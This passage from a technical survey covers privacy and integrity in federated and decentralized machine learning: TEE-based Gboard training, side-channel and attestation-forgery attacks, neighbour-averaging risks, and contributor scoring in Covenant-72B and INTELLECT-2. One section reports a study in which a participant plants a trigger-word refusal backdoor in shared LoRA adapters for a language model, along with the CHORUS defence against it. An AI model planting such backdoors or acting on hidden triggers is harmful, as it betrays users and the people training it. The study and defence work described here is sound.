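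In an audit, a phone receives only about 5 KB and sends back 64 bytes. With ten million phones, 10,000 rounds would require only about one audit for every eight phones.

The system's weak point is that it relies on a trusted registry to certify that no more than 10% of the listed phones are corrupt, and someone who runs a phone service may be able to invent many more. If only half the phones are online, the corrupt 10% could make up 20% of the candidates, and the system needs more auditors. Google's design doesn't depend on such a limit. Eichner and colleagues explain that if a TEE clips every contribution and adds all the noise itself, it protects a real phone even if every other phone is fake.

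### What Gboard gained

The new system reaches more phones. In the old one, only 8.5 million phones contributed to the Japanese model described earlier. Another 20.5 million were available but never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected, so their owners' data influenced the model more.

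Using TEEs, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Interruptions became rare because phones only had to prepare and send their data. Most available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data.

Having all the uploads in advance also reduces the noise that training needs, because the program can spread each phone's contributions evenly instead of using whichever phones are charging. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the old system used some phones up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds in between. The new system used no phone more than three times and left at least 1,822 rounds between uses. This reduced the noise multiplier needed for the same privacy budget from 9.54 to 5.16.

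Google measures this budget in zCDP (zero-concentrated differential privacy), an alternative to $\varepsilon$ that makes it easier to add up the effect of Gaussian noise over many rounds. Smaller values mean stronger protection. If the budget is $\rho$ and an attacker starts with even odds on whether a phone contributed, the attacker can be right at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\rho/2}\right)$$

of the time, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula applies to Gaussian noise of the kind used here.

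Daly and colleagues tested an English model on users' phones, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best model from the new system had a budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. The attacker's limit, calculated with the formula, falls from about 71% to 63%. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not change significantly. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

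The budget could shrink further if the operator, who already cannot see what the uploads contain, could no longer see which ones each round uses. Google could then count the randomness of the selection as extra protection, as in the earlier calculations for randomly selected participants.

So far, Google has trained only models of up to 10 million parameters this way. A 7-billion-parameter language model is 700 times larger and would need graphics processors (GPUs), which the current workers don't use. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that privately training language models inside an ordinary processor's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training them on GPUs. Nvidia's newest GPUs support TEEs properly, but the previous generation needs slow encrypted transfers, and older ones offer no protection.

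Ge and colleagues reduced the extra time to between 4.4% and 14.9% by running most of the computation on unprotected GPUs, while a TEE added the noise and rechecked random steps. This suits a company that already holds its users' data and wants to prove that it added the noise. It wouldn't work for Gboard, because the unprotected GPUs would expose what people typed.

### Is it still federated learning?

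In 2024, Google proposed a broader definition of federated learning. It still requires several parties to solve a machine-learning problem together under a coordinating service, but it no longer specifies where the training happens. Instead, participants should keep "full control over their data", decide which programs may use it, and know how those programs anonymize the results. Google bases this definition on four principles: collecting and exposing as little data as possible, anonymizing results, giving users information and control, and letting outsiders verify the system.

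There is a good case for Google's move to attested hardware. Keeping raw data on the phone protects it less than people might expect, since attacks such as DAGER can recover exact text from a gradient. In Google's old system, a determined user could inspect the software on the phone but could not check what the server did. Now anyone can find out before an upload which programs may process it, even without a participating phone.

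But the new definition no longer requires data to stay on the device, which is the feature most people associate with federated learning. Someone who reads that Gboard uses federated learning may reasonably conclude that their words stay on their phone. An upload also remains usable until its key expires, whereas a phone in the old system contributed nothing once it stopped taking part. "Full control" is an overstatement too, because users can opt out, but Google's software decides on their behalf which policies to accept.

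The definition is also so broad that hospitals sending encrypted scans to a TEE in the cloud could call this federated learning, although it would look much like ordinary central training with better security. Under either definition, a company should tell people plainly whether their raw data leaves the device.

### Papaya and OpenFL

Meta and Intel use TEEs in systems that keep the training data with the participants. Meta's Papaya, published in 2022, has phones compute their own updates and uses Intel's older SGX technology to combine them. SGX protects a single program in an area called an enclave, rather than a whole virtual machine.

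Loading millions of weights from every phone into an enclave would take a long time, so Papaya sends the enclave only the encrypted seeds of the masks. As in LightSecAgg, the participants send masked updates to the ordinary server, which adds them up and subtracts the sum of the masks. Papaya's enclave regenerates the masks from their seeds and reveals only their sum.

Each phone in Papaya sends its update when it finishes, without waiting for the others, and the server gives the updates different weights. According to Eichner and colleagues, outsiders can't verify Papaya's privacy properties as they can those of Google's design.

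Intel's OpenFL, also from 2022, can run enclaves on the participants' computers as well as on the server. A hospital can then train a model that its staff can't copy. The server's enclave can also check which program ran at the hospital before accepting an update. This would stop a hospital from writing an update of 500 by hand or multiplying a backdoor by ten. It would not stop the hospital from giving the approved program scans with swapped labels, because attestation doesn't check whether the data is correct.

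| System | What enters the TEE | Who has the machine | What a broken TEE could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 | Training data from phones | Google or its data centre | What users typed |
| Papaya | Seeds of the masks | Meta or its data centre | Each phone's update |
| OpenFL, at participants | The model and local data | The participant | The model, to the participant |

### Watching memory from outside

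All of these systems fail if the hardware's security fails. Eichner and colleagues argue that an attack on Google's design requires both a flaw in the TEE and an operator who exploits it. They exclude physical attacks, side channels and processor flaws from the protection they claim, and researchers have since demonstrated attacks of all three kinds.

The hypervisor can't read a TEE's memory, but it can see which 4 KB pages the program uses, and often which 64-byte blocks within them. These access patterns are a side channel, meaning they can leak information through something other than the program's output. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) used traces of these accesses to test code that Google had deployed on AMD hardware. Gboard uses this code to discover popular new words without revealing rare ones.

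As an illustration, the program was run twice on web addresses submitted by ten users. In one run, all ten submitted "normal.com". In the other, nine did, and the tenth submitted "embarrassing.com". The second run had two different addresses to count, so the program went through its loop one more time. This extra pass was visible from outside, even though the published result would have hidden the rare address.

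An attacker can make this clearer by surrounding one real user with 99 fake ones who all submit the same address. In a simplified version of the program, Zhang and colleagues could then always tell which of two addresses the real user had submitted. They also tested a harder case with 1,000 popular sites, of which 301 had endings such as ".co.jp" that hint at a user's country or language. The attack was always right about whether the user had visited one of the 301, and it often identified which one.

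Zhang and colleagues added a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average for a strong setting, to hide the number of entries. This worked for the step that adds noise, but the earlier counting step still exposed the user.

The attacker has to control the hypervisor, insert fake users, and get the victim's data to a machine it is watching. An independent gateway between the phones and the servers would make the last step harder. The experiments also tested word counting, not the training of Gboard's models. But language models look up each word in a table, and these lookups could leak in a similar way. If each row is 1 KB, a 4 KB page holds four rows, so an operator who sees which page the program reads could narrow a word down to four candidates.

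A program can also leak data on purpose. In another test, Zhang and colleagues wrote a malicious function that had no permission to output anything but still sent data to the hypervisor by changing different blocks of memory. It sent 497,000 bits per second, enough to transmit a 1,000-character message in about 16 milliseconds. Google's new system allows secret functions to process each user's data, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that side channels limit the guarantee in that case.

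*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists page faults and competition for shared cache among the activity a host can observe on Intel's TDX. Intel, AMD and Arm all treat page and cache leakage as outside what their TEEs protect against, leaving software developers to deal with it. AMD has designed features for its newer chips that hide encrypted memory and performance counters from the hypervisor, but these don't cover page and cache activity.

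### Forged attestation

Stealing the key that signs attestation reports is worse than watching one program, because the attacker can forge a report containing an approved program's measurement and the attacker's own public key. In Google's system, the key service would accept the attacker's ordinary computer as a genuine root and send it the decryption keys. One stolen key could expose every upload whose policy accepts that type of chip, unless the key service also restricts which individual chips it accepts.

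In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from both Intel and AMD systems using a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device costs less than $1,000 to build from off-the-shelf parts. In some cases, the extracted keys included attestation keys from fully updated machines.

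TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. SecurityWeek reported that both manufacturers published advisories. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Eichner and colleagues excluded such attacks partly because they require great sophistication, but that reason is much weaker now that the equipment is cheap.

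A threat model can reasonably exclude physical access if the attacker is a hacker on the internet or an employee who can only log in remotely, but this is harder to justify if the attacker is the company that owns the building. OpenFL's enclaves are even more exposed because they are in the participants' own buildings.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, forged attestation on AMD's third-generation EPYC server chips (Milan) using only software, without physical access. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, which many servers allow through their remote-management controller.

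AMD had designed these chips so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. Each chip hashes a secret seed many times to produce a signing key for its current firmware, with more rounds of hashing for older versions. In a simplified example, version 10's key might be the seed hashed 245 times, and version 20's the seed hashed 235 times. Version 20 can compute version 10's key by hashing ten more times, but version 10 can't reverse the hashing to get version 20's.

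Shen and Qin got around this by extracting the original seed. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. The seed is stored in 256 fuses, which the chip prevents such code from reading but not from changing. A fuse can go from 0 to 1 but never back. The attacker sets one fuse to 1, restarts the machine and checks whether the signing key has changed, which happens only if the fuse was 0. Repeating this for every fuse reveals the whole seed, and with it the keys for every firmware version.

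AMD replied that no action was necessary, since the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is unconvincing because the hashing was meant to make old flaws harmless, and an attacker can still reinstall the old firmware. The flaw is in startup code that AMD can't change after manufacture. Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't help, because an attacker can forge a report with any version. To be safe from this attack, a key service has to reject Milan chips altogether.

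Other flaws are easier to deal with. AMD fixed the flaw behind StackWarp, a 2026 attack that could alter what a protected program did, with an update that also raised the version number, so a key service can require the new version.

Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, and recommend protecting data with cryptography even inside the TEE. Google does this for the SafetyCore statistics, which require only a sum. If an attacker breaks into that TEE, the contributions are still encrypted. Gboard's new training program has to work with the examples themselves, so an attacker who breaks into its TEE can read what people typed.

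## Aggregating without a central server

Attested hardware lets participants check what a server is running, but they can also do without a server. In neighbour averaging, each participant exchanges models with a few others and averages theirs with its own. Alternatively, participants publish their updates and follow a shared protocol so that each can compute the same aggregate.

### One round on a ring

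*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) studies a standard form of neighbour averaging. Each participant trains its model, sends it to its neighbours, and takes the plain average of its own model and theirs. Suppose four hospitals form a ring, A–B–C–D and back to A, and hold the values 0, 4, 8 and 4 for one weight.

| Hospital | Own value | Neighbours' values | New value |
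|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 and 4 | 2.67 |
| B | 4 | 0 and 8 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 4 and 4 | 5.33 |
| D | 4 | 8 and 0 | 4 |

A server would give every hospital the overall average, 4, in one step. On the ring, A and C are still 1.33 away from it after one round, and 0.44 away after a second if the hospitals don't train in between. In practice they do train between rounds, which pushes their models apart again.

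Information travels slowly through sparse networks. Pasquini and colleagues calculate that in a chain of five participants, the fifth participant's update has 1/54 of its original strength when it reaches the first. Until the network converges, each participant's model mostly reflects their own data and their neighbours' data.

### What neighbours can see and change

Without a server, no single party receives every update, chooses who takes part or hands out a false aggregate, and no single breakdown stops the training. *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2024) describes removing such threats as a main motivation for these systems, but warns that new privacy threats replace them. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that decentralisation offers no security advantage, because any participant can gain access to what only the server used to see.

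On the ring, B receives A's model every round. To find A's gradient, B must also know the weights from which A started training, and these depend on D's model. If B connects to D as well, it knows all three values that A averaged and can work out the result, 2.67. When A next sends 2.47, B knows that A's training changed the weight by −0.2, which is enough to attempt gradient inversion. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed images this way from a batch of 16. B doesn't need the connection to D in the first round if everyone starts from the same weights, or once the models have converged.

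Each model reveals more about its owner when participants have few neighbours, but having many neighbours lets an attacker combine what it receives to isolate one participant's contribution. Pasquini and colleagues argue that privacy can at best equal that of ordinary federated learning, and only if every participant connects to every other, which requires a lot of communication.

A node can also send a false value to some neighbours and its true value to others. If B sends −8 to A and its true value, 4, to C, A ends the round at −1.33 instead of 2.67, and C does not detect the discrepancy.

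False identities make this worse. In many designs participants choose their own neighbours, so the attacker, B, could connect to A under four names. A would then average its own value, D's value and four from B, giving B control of two-thirds of the result instead of one-third. A robust rule such as the median fails here because most of the values come from B. Hospitals can check who their neighbours are, but participants in an open network usually can't.

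Even one attacker with one identity can spread a backdoor to other participants' models. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 participants who exchanged LoRA adapters for a language model. One of them trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. The backdoor had little visible effect for twelve rounds, then spread. By the last round, the worst-affected honest model refused up to 78% of triggered requests, compared with 5% without an attacker.

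Their defence, CHORUS, requires everyone who receives the same adapter to test it. Each receiver shows the adapter an example of a refusal and counts how often it copies the example, which a backdoored adapter does more readily. The receivers then share their scores and vote. A second test looks for refusal sentences that the adapter has memorised. In the main experiment, the first test alone missed 10% of the attacker's adapters, the second alone missed 8%, and the two together missed none. CHORUS reduced the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%.

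These experiments covered only refusal backdoors. The method also requires an honest majority in every neighbourhood, which an attacker could overturn by creating false identities. The vote assumes that all receivers are judging the same adapter, but an attacker could send the backdoored version to one neighbour and clean ones to the others, who would outvote the victim. Only the second test, which each receiver decides for itself, could then catch the backdoor. Comparing signed hashes of the adapters would show that the neighbours had received different versions.

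### Masks and shares among neighbours

The pairwise masks of secure aggregation also work within a neighbourhood. If B adds 30 to its value and D subtracts 30 from its own, A learns only the sum of the two values, 8. B needs a different mask for the model it sends to C. Because B and D aren't connected, A may have to pass their keys between them, as a server does for phones. B and D then need a way to check the keys they receive.

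Small, overlapping neighbourhoods weaken this protection. A needs only D's help to learn B's value. An attacker using two names might also obtain the sum of B and D (8) and the sum of B, C and D (16), then subtract the first from the second to get C's value.

Ghavamipour, Zhao and Turkmen (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning*, adapt secret sharing instead, for groups in which everybody is connected. In a small version, each hospital picks a random number and adds it to its value once for A's share, twice for B's, three times for C's and four times for D's. Here the random numbers are 3, 5, 1 and 2:

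| Value | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Share for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's, 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| B's, 4 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| C's, 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| D's, 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 27 | 38 | 49 | 60 |

Each hospital adds up the shares it received and announces only the total. The totals rise by 11 each time, so going back one step from 27 gives 16, the sum of the four values, and the average is 4. Any two totals are enough to find the sum, so the round can still finish if D goes offline after handing out its shares.

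The weakness of this version is that two hospitals can also pool their shares of C's value, 9 and 10, and recover 8. Ghavamipour and colleagues therefore suggest a threshold of just over half the group, which requires more random numbers per value. They assume everyone is semi-honest.

The basic method creates a lot of traffic. With 1,000 participants and a million weights, each participant would send about a billion shares, or 4 GB at four bytes each, and then the same amount again for the totals. Ghavamipour and colleagues developed two further protocols to reduce this traffic, and can also pack several values into one share.

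### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a log that many computers store and extend by agreement. Each block of entries contains a hash of the previous block, so altering an old entry causes a mismatch with the hash stored in the next block. If a participant has to post a hash of its model before sending the model, the recipients can check that they all received the same one. The log also fixes the order of submissions, which makes it harder to replay an old update or deny having sent one.

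*QuantumChain* (Douros, Dalampekis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for banks in which little of the security comes from the blockchain itself. The chain stores a hash of each encrypted update with the sender, round and time. Homomorphic encryption hides the updates, and separate trust scores reduce the weight of unreliable ones. A server still combines the updates. The researchers simulated the chain on a local test network, so they did not test agreement among independent banks.

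A hash of a poisoned update is just as valid as a hash of an honest one. A blockchain also doesn't keep weights secret. If participants post readable updates, everyone on the network can try to reconstruct the training data. A blockchain also doesn't show whether ten accounts belong to ten people.

### Covenant-72B: scoring updates from strangers

Public training runs apply these ideas and let anyone join. Participants mostly contribute computing power, and the training text is public, so the main problem is integrity. As Long points out, paying people for computation gives them a reason to fake it.

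Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a 72-billion-parameter language model that strangers trained over the internet. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors in its own token. Anyone could register without approval, but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. A round worked like this:

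1. Each participant trained its copy of the model for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and compressed the update more than 146-fold.
2. It uploaded the update to cloud storage that all participants could read.
3. A validator scored updates and selected up to 20 contributors.
4. Every participant downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and applied the result to its own copy.

The scoring system, Gauntlet, dates from an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, measure how much an update $\Delta$ reduces the model's error $L$ on a sample of text $D$:

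$$\text{score} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model and $\beta$ is a small step size. The validator calculates this for random text and for the text it had assigned to that participant. If the error falls by 0.004 on the assigned text and 0.002 on the random text, the participant probably did its own training. A participant that copied another's update would, on average, do no better on its assigned text than on the random text. Its running score would drift towards zero, and it would gradually lose its pay and its place in the average.

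Gauntlet also discourages people from registering many times. Payments grow with the square of the score, so one update scoring 10 would earn ten times as much as ten updates scoring 1 each would earn together. This deters people who want money, but it may not deter a saboteur. The hardware requirement is the greater obstacle. To fill 11 of the 20 places with useful updates, an attacker would need about 88 B200 GPUs, which are expensive, but a large company or a state could afford them.

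On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and 16.9 of those updates were included in the aggregate. The protocol scaled updates relative to their median length, so a single attacker whose update was accepted would have contributed roughly 6% of the aggregate.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the scores may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a participant with a good record can submit a bad update before its score falls. In the smaller run, the validators fully tested only five participants per round while 15 contributed, so they accepted most updates based on the senders' past performance. A backdoored update could also score well if it improved predictions on ordinary text.

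The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 32.7% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet by approved participants. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. The run showed that strangers can train a large working model, but this one was not near the frontier, since LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Every participant had the full weights, unlike in Pluralis's split models, and the organisers later released those weights under an open licence.

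### INTELLECT-2: recomputing the work

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) accepted no updates from strangers, so they didn't have to judge whether such updates were safe. Their company, Prime Intellect, trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. Outside workers generated the attempts at maths and coding problems, and a trusted cluster used them to compute every change to the weights.

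To show that they had used the right model, workers attached to each answer a compact record of the model's internal activations, taken every 32 tokens. A validator then fed the finished answer back through the model and compared the activations with the record. Checking an answer this way can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. Further checks were meant to catch answers that a smaller model had written or that ended too early. The system also assigned the problems, so workers couldn't pick easy ones.

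If a file failed, the system discarded it, penalised the worker and removed that worker from the pool. Validators could check only a random sample because workers didn't know which files the validators would choose.

Recomputation gives stronger evidence than Gauntlet's scores that a contributor did the prescribed work. But it is less suited to checking training updates if participants may choose their own settings or use extra data, as Gauntlet encourages. Jaghouar and colleagues report that their trained model outperformed QwQ-32B, the model they started from. Workers received the new weights throughout training, and Prime Intellect published the final version.

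### Validators in place of a server

| | Ordinary server | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which contributions count | The server | A validator | Trusted validators |
| Who computes the new weights | The server | Every participant | A trusted cluster |
| Who receives the weights during training | Selected participants | Every participant | Every worker |

INTELLECT-2 used computing power from outside contributors but kept central control of the model. Its ledger recorded who owned the run and who contributed, and Prime Intellect's software assigned the tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that this central coordination requires trust and could be a single point of failure.

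In Covenant-72B, a validator could not secretly miscalculate the average, because every participant computed it from updates that all of them could read. But a validator could still favour some participants or leave out others. Bittensor is designed to limit this by combining several validators' scores. Each validator deposits tokens, called its stake, and the chain cuts back scores that are far from the stake-weighted median. A validator can therefore gain influence by buying more tokens, though not by registering more names.

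In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, this vote determined only the payments. The validator with the largest stake supplied the list of accepted participants and the saved models that newcomers started from. Lidin and colleagues described this as a simplification that later versions could decentralise.

Stake can also be highly concentrated. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied all 64 active Bittensor subnets, the separate markets in which projects such as Covenant run. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and their data ends in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed its rules.

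Even if anyone can join the network, participants must also trust the people who control the blockchain's software. On Bittensor, a three-person group approves upgrades. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling that group and of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied being able to suspend payments but did not respond to the claim about upgrades, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

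Hospitals could not use Covenant's design unchanged. Gauntlet's test for copying works because the validator knows which text each participant should have used, and a hospital would have to hand over patient records to allow the same comparison. The validator also has to read each participant's update, and in Covenant all the other participants could read it too. A hospital would therefore expose to every other member the individual updates that secure aggregation hides even from the server.
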